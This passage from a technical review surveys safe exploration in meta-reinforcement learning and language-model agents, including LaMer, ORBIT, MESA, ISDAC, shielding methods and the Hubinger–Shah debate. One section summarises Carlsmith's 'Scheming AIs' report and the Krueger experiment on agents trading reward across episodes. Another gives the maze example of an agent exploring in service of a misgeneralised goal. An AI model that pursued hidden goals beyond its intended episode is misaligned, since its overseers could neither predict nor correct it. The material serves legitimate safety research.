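| LaMer | 1 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer | 3 | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the agent that had memory, which LaMer beat by 8 to 15 percentage points. Both methods used the same number of training episodes, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

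LaMer's first attempts were worse than the ordinary agent's in MineSweeper and Webshop. That is acceptable when two more attempts follow, but a user who needs the first attempt to succeed would be better off with the ordinary agent. In Sokoban the visible board leaves nothing to discover, so LaMer's gain there must come from revising bad plans.

The reflections helped more than the record of what had happened. With only the reflections in its context, the model solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% with only the record and 74.4% with both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the shorter text gives the model more focused guidance. LaMer also transferred better to new kinds of household tasks in a text-based simulation. It solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type missing from training, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

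### Transfer to games that were not in training

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of transfer in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and then tested it on mazes and Mastermind. Each trial had three episodes, and the reward was the number of successes, with no discount for delay. The context kept the full record of earlier episodes, and the model received no instruction to reflect on them.

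The training algorithm generates four trials per task and compares each trial's reward with their average. It reinforces every action in a better-than-average trial, including those in failed episodes. The 8-billion-parameter ORBIT model solved 55% of mazes in the third episode, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22% for the original model. In Mastermind the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%, so ordinary training made the model slightly worse. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model that has since been superseded.

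These scores alone do not show that the model explores better. *When Greedy Wins* raises this problem for bandits, where a trained model can lose less reward without learning a robust exploration strategy. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted the new squares that agents visited in a maze after a failed first episode. The ORBIT model visited 4.69 on average, the ordinary agent 4.11 and the original model 1.64. Most of the increase came with ordinary training, which suggests that ORBIT's advantage comes partly from making better use of what it finds.

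Other recent methods vary what carries over between attempts and which attempts count toward the reward. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents against a pool of opponents, using only the reward from the final episode. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies reflection between attempts to agents that search for information. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second model reads the record of earlier episodes and writes guidance for the agent, which receives nothing else from those episodes. The second model is instructed to mark hazards with "DO NOT" in bold, but nothing forces the agent to follow these warnings.

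### What a failed attempt costs

AdA, PAPRIKA, LaMer and ORBIT all trained without a limit on harm during exploration. Their training rewarded success, and in PAPRIKA's case speed, but did not measure harm separately. The tests of larger models had no such limit either. JafariRaviz and colleagues cap the number of queries, and ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions, but neither distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones, so a high score on these tests is not evidence that a model explores safely.

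In LaMer's version of MineSweeper, opening a cell that contains a mine ends the episode with a reward of 0, the same as any other failure. The board then resets, and the agent has lost one attempt but knows where a mine is. If that knowledge makes later success likely enough, training can reinforce the decision to open the cell. In Webshop, a failed attempt can end with the agent buying the wrong shoes. A real shop would charge for them, but in the simulation the purchase costs nothing because the next attempt starts afresh.

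Tajwar and colleagues used synthetic tasks partly because a model that gathers training data in the real world can make critical errors. Synthetic tasks keep errors made during training inside a simulation, but the trained model still explores the way it learned to when people use it in real environments. Separate research gives in-context agents an explicit safety budget.

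## Why a learned explorer is harder to keep safe

An epsilon-greedy robot experiments at a rate its designer chose. The designer of a meta-trained robot doesn't know in advance how often it will experiment, or with what, because that depends on the kitchens it trained in, the length of its trials and everything it has seen since the current trial began. In December 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that this makes safe exploration a very different problem. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disputed parts of the argument, and the discussion that followed led to the distinction between inner and outer exploration.

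### Checking the policy and the environment separately

Hubinger's argument begins with random exploration. Suppose engineers are satisfied that the robot is safe when it takes the actions it rates highest. They then only have to check the random actions, which don't depend on anything the robot has learned. If acting at random is safe on average in the robot's environment, so is the exploration. Hubinger regards this as an ordinary engineering question. The engineers can put away the knives and measure what random movements do to the rest of the kitchen. If one random action in 1,000 breaks something and the robot acts at random 5% of the time, exploration breaks something about once in 20,000 actions. If the robot acts at random only 1% of the time, that falls to once in 100,000.

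The policy and the random exploration are not entirely separate, because the policy determines where the robot is when it takes a random action. A sudden swing of the arm does less harm beside an empty table than beside a pan of hot oil. But engineers can still observe the policy without exploration before adding the random actions.

A learned explorer can't be divided into a part that explores and a part that does the task. The same network decides when a kitchen robot opens a cabinet to see what's inside and when it cooks, and it has no setting that turns exploration off. Tests in familiar kitchens don't help much either, because the robot has little reason to explore surroundings it recognizes and explores most in the kinds of kitchens where engineers have tested it least.

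One of Shah's two objections was that machine learning researchers usually take "safe exploration" to mean that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. An epsilon-greedy agent fails that standard, since a random action can lead it into a trap. Hubinger agreed, and said the claim was only about safety on average.

Shah also objected that Hubinger had treated two kinds of exploration as one. Hubinger had counted entropy bonuses and novelty bonuses like the one in HyperX as learned exploration, but people wrote those rules. Shah called this across-episode exploration, in which the training algorithm gathers varied experience to find out where the reward is. A learned policy decides what to try only in within-episode exploration, where it investigates which environment it is in so that it can adapt its behaviour. Shah added that this was already common. OpenAI Five, a system that played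 the video game Dota 2, had trained on games with randomized settings, and it learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current game.

Hubinger accepted the distinction and restated the argument in January 2020. An agent that maximizes reward within an episode will explore within that episode without an added incentive, but designers have to add one for exploration across episodes, and it can conflict with earning reward. Hubinger therefore described safe exploration research as trying to make across-episode exploration less harmful. The danger is greatest when an agent learns in the real world, where it might crash a car to collect data about crashes.

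### What counts as one episode

Shah's "episode" corresponds to a whole trial in meta-reinforcement learning, because Shah meant all of an agent's experience in one sampled environment. A meta-trained robot stays in the same kitchen for several dinners. If it searches the cabinets during the first dinner and uses that knowledge during the third, that is within-episode exploration in Shah's sense, even though the environment has reset twice in between.

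Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit that designers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one dinner. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly pressures the agent to optimize. For a robot trained with RL², this is the trial, because the objective adds up the rewards from all the dinners in the trial.

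Designers can be wrong about which period's rewards they are training an agent to pursue. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or cooperate by leaving 10 points for the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should take the point, and simple policy-gradient agents learned to do so. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. According to Carlsmith, an agent that often cooperates also often receives the 10 points, which raises the average reward it has recorded for cooperating. The algorithm ignored future episodes, but under some settings it still taught agents to give up reward in one episode to benefit the next,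 as an agent must do when a probe lowers its current reward.

Selection between agents can have a similar effect. If researchers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game, they favour agents that give up points in earlier games to prepare for the last one.

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, tentatively predicted that episodes would become obsolete and that the two kinds of exploration would then merge. Ray's reason was that people learn without episodes. Language-model agents that keep notes from one attempt to the next have already moved some way in this direction.

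Shah replied by suggesting that exploration be called inner if training rewards it and outer if it doesn't. This definition works without episode boundaries. When training ends, engineers can switch off outer exploration by no longer adding variation to the agent's behaviour, but inner exploration is part of the trained policy and remains wherever the policy is used.

Hubinger agreed with Ray that the two kinds could merge, but worried about the purpose of an agent's exploration. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, and it learns to look for arrows instead of exits. In a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit, skilful exploration helps the agent find the arrow, but it has no reason to visit both places to find out which one its trainers wanted. Its exploration serves the goal it already has and doesn't correct it. Shah pointed out that an agent uncertain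 about its goal would have a reason to investigate, and Hubinger answered that it is unclear how to give an agent the right uncertainty. An agent can also do harm while exploring even if its goal is exactly what its designers intended.

### A test that is harmless in nine kitchens out of ten

Suppose the robot can earn 6 points per episode by cooking on a hotplate. The kitchen also has an old oven, which would earn 10 points per episode if the robot knew how to use it. To learn how, the robot has to run the oven at full heat for the whole first episode, which earns nothing. In 10% of kitchens, this test also scorches the wall, which takes 20 points off the reward and counts as 1 unit of cost. Ordinary cooking never causes damage, and the robot can't tell beforehand which kitchens are dangerous.

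Over a trial of $K$ episodes, testing the oven earns on average

$$10(K-1) - 0.1 \times 20 = 10K - 12$$

points, and the hotplate earns $6K$. The two are equal at three episodes. At four, testing earns 28 points and the hotplate 24, so meta-training on the total reward favours the test from then on. With two episodes it favours the hotplate, by 12 points to 8. An engineer who lengthens the training trials from two episodes to four, for reasons unrelated to safety, can therefore change the robot from one that never runs the test to one that always does.

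A larger penalty for damage would deter the robot, but it has to grow with the length of the trial. For a trial of $K$ episodes, the penalty must exceed $40K - 100$ points, which is 300 for ten episodes and 1,100 for thirty. Knowing more about the danger would not always deter the robot. With the original penalty of 20 points and trials of at least eight episodes, the test is worthwhile even for a robot that knows it is in a dangerous kitchen, because it gains more from learning to use the oven than it loses from damaging the wall.

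An explorer trained like DREAM's would run the test whatever the damage, as long as the result helps identify how to cook well in that kitchen, because its objective rewards information and penalizes only time. *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* proposes a change with a similar effect. Meta-learning agents lose reward for mistakes they make while adapting, which may make them too cautious, so each new environment would begin with a fixed play time in which nothing earns or loses reward. If the first dinner is play time, the training signal leaves out the 20 points lost for the wall, and running the test increases total reward if even one scored dinner follows. E-RL² also ignores losses during its exploratory episodes. These methods make exploration easier to learn by removing a signal that could have taught the robot to avoid harmful tests.

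### Five meanings of "safe"

Suppose the owner sets a limit of 0.2 on the cost of each episode. The table compares three robots over trials of ten episodes. The second robot decides at random whether to run the test, until it has run it once. All three switch to the oven as soon as they know how to use it.

| Robot | Expected cost in episode 1, all kitchens | Expected cost in episode 1, dangerous kitchen | Chance of damage within ten episodes, dangerous kitchen | Average total reward, all kitchens |
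|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests immediately | 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 88 |
| Tests with probability 0.2 per episode | 0.02 | 0.2 | 89% | 75 |
| Never tests | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 |

If the limit applies to the *average over tasks*, the robot that tests immediately is safe, because its expected cost of 0.1 is half the limit. This might satisfy a company that owns all the kitchens and pays for all the repairs, but it doesn't protect a family in a dangerous kitchen, whose wall is certain to be scorched. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) distinguishes earlier methods that satisfy constraints only in expectation from those that satisfy them uniformly across tasks.

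A stricter requirement limits the *expected cost on each task*. The robot that tests immediately now fails, since its expected cost in a dangerous kitchen is five times the limit. But by the second episode it has finished the test and cooks normally, at no cost. If the limit applies only to the robot's final policy, the robot therefore passes in every kitchen, including those where it scorched the wall during the test. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that one earlier method guarantees a feasible policy after adaptation but doesn't address safety during adaptation.

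Their own definition covers *every policy used during adaptation*. If an algorithm runs the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ one after another on the new task, its exploration is safe only if every one of them is feasible there. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require the same of an agent learning a single task over $N$ episodes:

$$J_C(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n \in \{1,\dots,N\}$$

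The agent may earn little reward while it learns, but it must keep its expected cost within the limit from the first episode. The robot that tests right away does not meet this requirement, because its first policy exceeds the limit in a dangerous kitchen.

The robot that tests with probability 0.2 passes. It follows what Ni and Kamgarpour call a mixture policy, which picks one of several policies at random at the start and then follows that policy throughout. Here the robot picks the test 20% of the time and the hotplate 80% of the time, so its expected cost in a dangerous kitchen is exactly 0.2. Nonetheless, the chance that it has damaged the wall by the end of ten episodes is

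$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The limit reduces the average reward from 88 points to 75 and prevents damage to the wall in only 11% of the dangerous kitchens. Every episode satisfies the limit, but nothing limits the total cost over the trial. If the owner had instead limited the expected cost to 0.2 across all ten episodes, the robot could have damaged the wall in at most 20% of the dangerous kitchens. Whether a limit applies to each episode or to the whole trial can therefore matter more than its size.

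When an agent's weights stay fixed, "every policy used during adaptation" needs some interpretation, because there is no series of updated networks to check. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent is meant to improve across episodes while satisfying the safety budget, and it adapts only through its growing context. Its policy in episode 5 is the same network as in episode 1, with a longer record as input. Checking every policy would mean checking the network's behaviour after every record it might encounter, and there are far too many possible records to test.

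None of these requirements forbids the damage itself. To forbid it, the limit must apply to *every state visited*, so that the robot never enters a state in which the wall is scorched. Only a robot that never tests can meet this requirement, because the dangerous kitchens look like all the others and a robot that sometimes tests will sometimes test in a dangerous one. A robot that never tests scores 28 points less per trial than one that tests immediately, and the gap grows by 4 points with every further episode. The robot could avoid the damage and score higher only if it had a harmless way to learn about the danger, such as asking the owner or reading an inspection report.

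The remaining meaning concerns *how often and how far* the agent exceeds its budget. Researchers can measure this even where nobody can guarantee anything. For a budget $\delta$ and an episode with total cost $G_c$, the excess is

$$[G_c - \delta]_+ = \max\{G_c - \delta,\, 0\}$$

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this positive part, which counts only overshoot, in its training procedure. An ordinary average lets safe episodes offset harmful ones. In a dangerous kitchen, the robot that tests immediately has a total cost of 1 over ten episodes, or 0.1 per episode, which is within the budget. But it exceeds the budget by 0.8 in one of the ten, so its violation rate is 10% and its average excess is 0.08. More safe episodes would lower the average excess but could not bring it to zero.

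Which of two robots looks safer can depend on which of these standards a researcher reports. Suppose a robot without memory runs the test with probability 0.2 in every episode, even if it has already run the test. In a dangerous kitchen, its expected cost is 0.2 per episode, so every policy it uses is feasible. But it exceeds the budget in 20% of its episodes, twice as often as the robot that tests immediately, even though that robot fails the feasibility requirement.

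Averages over episodes also hide the difference between one serious accident and many small ones. Ray expected harm to form a smooth range, with no sharp line between accidents and lesser harms such as movements that wear out a robot arm faster than necessary. When harm builds up gradually, an agent can track its remaining budget and change course. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which requires an episode's expected total cost to stay below the budget, defines the remaining budget as the original budget minus the cost so far. Tracking this number would not protect the wall, because damaging it takes the remaining budget from 0.2 to −0.8 in a single step, so the robot has to predict the damage before it acts.

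### Violations during meta-training

All five meanings apply to the trained agent in a new task. Damage during meta-training is a separate problem, which researchers usually handle by training in a simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour explicitly allow violations in this phase. Their training algorithm can try any action in any state of a simulated task, while in the real task it can only run a policy and observe the result. A robot that tested the oven in each of 100,000 simulated trials would scorch about 10,000 simulated walls, yet its exploration could still count as safe under their definition.

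Shah noted that Safety Gym instead counts constraint violations over the whole of training, because it is meant to encourage algorithms that learn with few accidents. Ray mentioned a joke that existing methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. An algorithm that learns from fewer attempts will usually also cause fewer accidents, but Ray expected that designers might eventually have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

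Simulated training is less useful when the simulator's estimate of the danger is wrong. Suppose the test damages the wall in half of all real kitchens but in only 10% of simulated ones. A robot trained on four-episode trials would still run the test, because that was the best policy in simulation. Its expected cost in the first episode, averaged over real kitchens, would be 0.5, so it would fail even the weakest of the five requirements. It would also earn less than it would by using the hotplate, 20 points compared with 24.

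Wendl and colleagues therefore use simulators or existing data more modestly, to obtain a cautious fallback policy. Their method, SOOPER, then explores the real environment with another policy. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback. If the total reaches the budget, the agent follows the fallback instead. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe, that the environment responds smoothly to actions, and that the agent's model gives reliable estimates of its errors.

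This restores part of the separation that Hubinger described. Engineers can check the fallback and the cost estimate without predicting everything the explorer will try. In the example, though, a sufficiently pessimistic estimate would have to allow for a dangerous kitchen, so the robot would keep using the hotplate even in all the kitchens where the oven was harmless.

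## Learned danger estimates that override the explorer: MESA and ISDAC

SOOPER's estimate of future cost applies to only one environment. The same movement may have a different result in a new kitchen, so an estimate of danger has to transfer to new environments or adapt to them. Several methods learn this estimate from earlier tasks and use it to replace actions that look dangerous, but otherwise don't interfere with the exploring policy.

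### Instincts that damp risky movements

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, split an agent into two networks. The policy network learns each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with random noise in its actions as outer exploration. The instinct network keeps the same weights in every task. It outputs an action of its own, $a^I$, and a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then executes a mixture of the instinct's action and the policy's noisy action $a^P$:

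$$a = m\,a^P + (1-m)\,a^I$$

Near a hazard, $m$ can fall towards 0, so that the instinct's action replaces the noisy one.

An evolutionary algorithm finds the instinct. In each generation, 480 agents learn four navigation tasks each, and the algorithm copies the highest-scoring 10% with small random changes. An agent's score includes a penalty for every step it spent in a hazard zone while learning. E-RL² and DREAM don't include this penalty.

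Over 20 repetitions, the evolved agents averaged 0.05 violations while learning to reach their goals, compared with 75.9 for agents that started from random weights. But agents that evolved without an instinct network averaged only 0.03, so the instinct did not make learning safer than evolution alone. It did help the agents reach their goals, raising their distance score, where 0 is best, from −11.3 to −3.9. The instinct also depended on the policy it had evolved with, since violations rose to 33.4 when the researchers paired it with a random one.

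Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, dropped the evolutionary loop. They trained the instinct on one task where collisions did no harm, gave it the policy's proposed action as an input, and used it to protect untrained policies on two other tasks. On one of these, the agent with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over a training run of about 64,500 episodes, far fewer than agents without one. Both papers assume that hazards can be recognized the same way in every task, so the instinct never has to adapt.

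### A safety critic with a recovery policy

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) drops part of this assumption. In its setting, the forbidden states stay the same across environments, but the movements that lead to them change. *MESA* builds on *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a method for single environments.

Recovery RL trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely a violation is after a given action. Let $c_t$ be 1 if state $s_t$ violates the constraint, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The risk then satisfies

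$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes later violations count for less. At each step, a task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the agent executes it. Otherwise, a recovery policy, trained only to lower the risk, chooses the action.

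The task policy trains only on reward, so it needs a way to learn that dangerous proposals do not advance the task. Suppose the robot proposes to pull a pan from under a stack of glasses, and the recovery policy draws the arm back. The training record then pairs the proposed pull with the actual result, a withdrawn arm and no pan. If the critic is accurate, the task policy in effect explores a safer kitchen, where dangerous actions have harmless results. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their method traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

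The critic can predict violations only after training on examples of them. Recovery RL gets these examples from data recorded in the environment where the robot will work, so someone has to record accidents there first.

### MESA: a critic that adapts from a little data

MESA (Meta-learning for Safe Adaptation) takes most of its examples from other environments. In the first phase, it uses MAML on recorded data to find starting weights for the critic, minimizing the critic's squared prediction error instead of maximizing return. In the second phase, the critic takes 100 to 500 further gradient steps on a small dataset from the new environment, and the recovery policy trains on the same data. In the third phase, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns a task in that environment, while the critic and recovery policy override actions estimated to be too dangerous and continue to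 update.

MESA therefore meta-learns what is dangerous, but not how to explore. The task policy starts from scratch and relies on outer exploration.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated environments. In two of them, a point had to reach a goal without touching walls, and its response to commands varied. In Cartpole, a cart had to balance a pole of unknown length. In the other two, a runner lost power in one joint. The two-legged HalfCheetah had to run without its head hitting the ground, and the four-legged Ant had to run without its torso hitting the ground. The table gives the approximate number of recorded steps, with violations in brackets.

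| Environment | Training datasets | Steps in each | Steps from the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
| Cartpole | 20 | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
| Ant | 3 | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

The main comparison was with a multi-task critic trained first on all the old data, pooled, and then on the new data. The other comparisons were with Recovery RL trained on only the new data, an algorithm with no safety mechanism, and two versions of CARL, which predicts the results of its actions with a learned model and plans cautiously where the model is uncertain.

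MESA cut violations by up to half while learning the tasks about as well as the best alternative. The advantage was clearest for HalfCheetah and Ant. In the navigation tasks, the multi-task critic did nearly as well, probably because mostly the same movements are safe under different dynamics. CARL did best in Navigation 1. It also mostly avoided violations with HalfCheetah and Ant, but only because it made little progress, so a low violation count is hard to interpret without the reward.

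MESA also did better than the multi-task critic when the HalfCheetah's joints lost only part of their power, a kind of fault absent from the training data. In Cartpole, the new pole was 1 unit long, which was also outside the training range of 0.4 to 0.8.

These comparisons count only the violations in the third phase. The data for the second phase came from a robot moving at random in the new environment, and for Ant those 40 episodes contain 11,200 steps that violate the safety constraint. Luo and colleagues suggest that accident logs from earlier deployments could supply data. This is plausible for the training environments, but a log from the new environment exists only if the robot has already had accidents there. The HalfCheetah agent did almost as well with a quarter of the data from the new environment (10 episodes), but did worse with an eighth.

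The critic also heavily discounts distant violations. In most of the experiments $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8, so a violation certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $0.8^k$. With a threshold of 0.1, the recovery policy takes over only when such a violation is at most 10 steps away. For Ant, where the threshold was 0.3, the limit is 5 steps. That may be enough time to recover from a stumble, but not to escape a hazard that requires more steps.

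### Safety that depends on belief

MESA's critic sees only the current state and action, so its estimate can't reflect what the agent has yet to find out about its task. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) instead defined safety over the hyper-state $s^+ = (s,b)$, which combines the physical state with the belief. They want a high probability that every state the agent visits is safe.

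Let $g(s^+_t)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't. The safety value of an action is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes that action and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$Q_h^\pi(s^+_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} g(s^+_t)\right]$$

A single violation makes the product zero. A full-heat test of the old oven scorches the wall in 10% of kitchens, so the test has a safety value of 0.9, while cooking on the hotplate has a value of 1. If the robot reads an inspection report showing that the oven is harmless, the test's value rises to 1, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

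The best achievable safety value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value now through the values one step later:

$$Q_h^*(s^+_t,a_t) = g(s^+_t)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a}\, Q_h^*(s^+_{t+1},a)\right]$$

The expectation covers everything the agent might observe next, and $s^+_{t+1}$ includes the agent's belief after that observation, so an action can have a higher safety value because it helps the agent find out about a danger. Suppose a robot finds a pan smoking on a stove with two unmarked knobs. One turns the burner off, and the other turns it up and sets the pan on fire. Turning a knob at random has a safety value of 0.5. If there is time to trace which knob turns the burner off, doing so first has a value of 1, because whichever knob it is, the robot can then be certain of avoiding a fire.

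### Why the safety value needs a discount

The true safety values satisfy this equation, but so do other values. Halving every value halves both sides, so the equation still holds, and it also holds when every value is zero. An algorithm trained only to satisfy the equation could learn any of these incorrect solutions and reject safe actions.

Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

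$$Q_h^*(s^+_t,a_t) = g(s^+_t)\left((1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a}\, Q_h^*(s^+_{t+1},a)\right]\right)$$

The added term, $1-\gamma_h$, fixes the scale of the estimates. The researchers prove that each application of the new equation shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma_h$ times its previous size, so only one solution remains.

The discounted value is still a probability. If the episode ended at random after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, the value would be the probability that it ended before any violation. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an action certain to cause a violation 10 steps later has a value of $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 0.10. If the violation comes 300 steps later, the value is about 0.95, so a filter could let the action through. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches the original value.

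For the same policy and discount factor, this number equals one minus the risk in Recovery RL and MESA. The formula adds a belief, which the proofs assume the agent updates exactly, by Bayes' rule.

### ISDAC: two actors and an override

The practical algorithm, ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), replaces the exact belief with a PEARL-style encoder that also takes safety measurements as input. The encoder learns from the errors of both reward critics and safety critics, so its latent variable $z$ can carry information about both reward and safety.

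ISDAC also has two policies, called actors. The task actor chooses actions with some randomness and seeks reward. The safety actor is deterministic and seeks only the highest safety value. At each step the agent draws a sample of $z$, the task actor proposes an action $a$, and the safety actor's action replaces it if

$$Q_h(s,a,z) < 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. The override operates both in meta-training and in new tasks, where all the weights stay fixed. During meta-training, a Lagrange multiplier also puts a price on low safety values, so that the task actor learns to make proposals that need no override.

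The critic network receives a single sample of $z$, whereas the theory uses the whole belief, and this difference matters for exploration. Suppose each sample clearly indicates either a harmless oven or a dangerous one. Before the robot has any evidence, 90% of its samples indicate a harmless oven, and for those the critic would estimate the safety of the test at close to 1. The agent draws a new sample at every step, so if the task actor keeps proposing the test, the filter has a 99% chance of letting it through within two steps, even in a dangerous kitchen. With the exact belief, the value would be 0.9 at both steps, and a filter with $\delta = 0.05$ would block the test. A real encoder may not separate the cases so cleanly, but nothing in the algorithm prevents it from doing so.

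In training, the critic's target is

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g + \gamma_h\, g\, Q_h(s',a',z)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the safety actor's choice there. The same $z$ appears before and after the step. The critic thus never calculates how an observation would change the belief, which was the reason for tracing the knob before turning it.

The threshold also doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. Because $a'$ comes from the safety actor, the critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the safety actor from then on, but the task actor makes another proposal at the next step. If 20 proposals in a row each carry an independent 5% risk, all of them can pass a filter with $\delta = 0.05$, but the chance of avoiding a violation is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Recovery RL trains its critic on the combined behaviour of both policies, so its estimate includes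 the risk of later proposals.

### Two experiments with a fixed speed limit

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two sets of tasks with the HalfCheetah robot. In the first, the robot had to run either forward or backward as fast as possible while keeping its speed at or below 6.0. The two directions were the only tasks, so the agent faced no new ones after meta-training. In the second set, the robot had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. The researchers used 100 target speeds for training and 30 others for testing. The robot can match a target below 1.5 without breaking the limit, but if the target is 3, it has to run at least 1.5 below it.

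The baselines were PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which penalizes expected cost. Over three training runs, PEARL earned high returns but often broke the limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, though violations stayed well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero with competitive returns. It did about as well as PEARL at low target speeds, but gave up reward at high ones to stay within the limit.

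This is good evidence that ISDAC can work out which speed the task rewards while obeying a known rule, but not that it can discover a danger. Every task in a set had the same speed limit. The robot's dynamics were also the same, since these task families, which Rakelly and colleagues also used, vary only the reward. An action's safety therefore depended on the robot's physical state, not on the task. A safety critic with no information about the task could in principle have done just as well, and the experiments don't include that comparison. Varying the speed limit between tasks, or giving the robot an unknown load, would have tested the central idea.

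Li and colleagues do not say what cost budget PEARL-Lagrangian had in the comparison, and an agent with a budget above zero is allowed some violations. They also don't say whether the reported episodes include those in which the agent was still gathering information about its task, when exploration is most likely to do harm. They left out the existing gradient-based methods for safe meta-reinforcement learning because they could not get those methods to perform well with the amount of data available.

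### A shield tested on hidden dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to what ISDAC's theory requires. Its simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle within a boundary while gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia changed from episode to episode. The agent could not observe these quantities. They ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The hardest tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and had more obstacles.

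The agent estimates the current dynamics from its recent movements. When the agent gets near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action on the safety of the predicted outcome, minus a margin based on how wrong recent predictions have been, and picks one of the actions with the best scores. If none looks safe, it picks the least unsafe one. The shield runs these checks on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task.

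The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, generally balanced return and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those six received the true values of the hidden quantities. Two of them also kept violations low outside the training range but earned less reward.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps. If prediction errors exceed the margin with probability at most $\delta$, that share is at most

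$$\delta + \bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The number $\bar\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how often no safe action is available. With the 2% error rate from the experiments, the bound is 2% if a safe action is always available and 51% if $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The theorem doesn't determine $\bar\varepsilon$, so by itself it doesn't guarantee a low rate.

The shield checks only one or two steps ahead, and its predictor needs 1,000 recorded episodes before policy training begins. The designers also supply the formula that calculates from the robot's position and surroundings whether a state is unsafe, so the robot has to learn how its body will move but not which things around it are harmful.

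## Safety constraints in gradient-based meta-learning: from task averages to every update

MESA, ISDAC and the shield for hidden dynamics override actions that look dangerous. Another group of methods builds the safety constraint into the updates that adapt the policy. Like MAML, they give the agent a meta-trained starting policy, which it updates several times in the new task. Each updated policy has to act in the real kitchen to gather data for the next update, so a robot that makes ten updates cooks with eleven policies. The methods differ in how many of those policies must stay within the cost budget and whether the budget applies to each kitchen or only to the average over kitchens.

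### A guarantee for the average task

Khattar, Ding and colleagues gave the first guarantees for this setting in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which they first presented in 2023. Tasks arrive one at a time. In task $t$, the agent starts with a policy $\pi_{t,0}$ and runs $M$ steps of CRPO, an existing algorithm for a single CMDP. CRPO raises the reward while the cost is within budget and lowers the cost when it isn't. After each task, a meta-learner adjusts the starting policy and the step size $\alpha_t$ for the next one.

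If the agent knows the exact values of its actions, the same expression bounds both the reward it loses in a task and the amount by which its final policy exceeds the budget:

$$\frac{2}{\alpha_t M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^*\,\|\,\pi_{t,0})\big] + \frac{4\,\alpha_t\, c_{\max}^2\, |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

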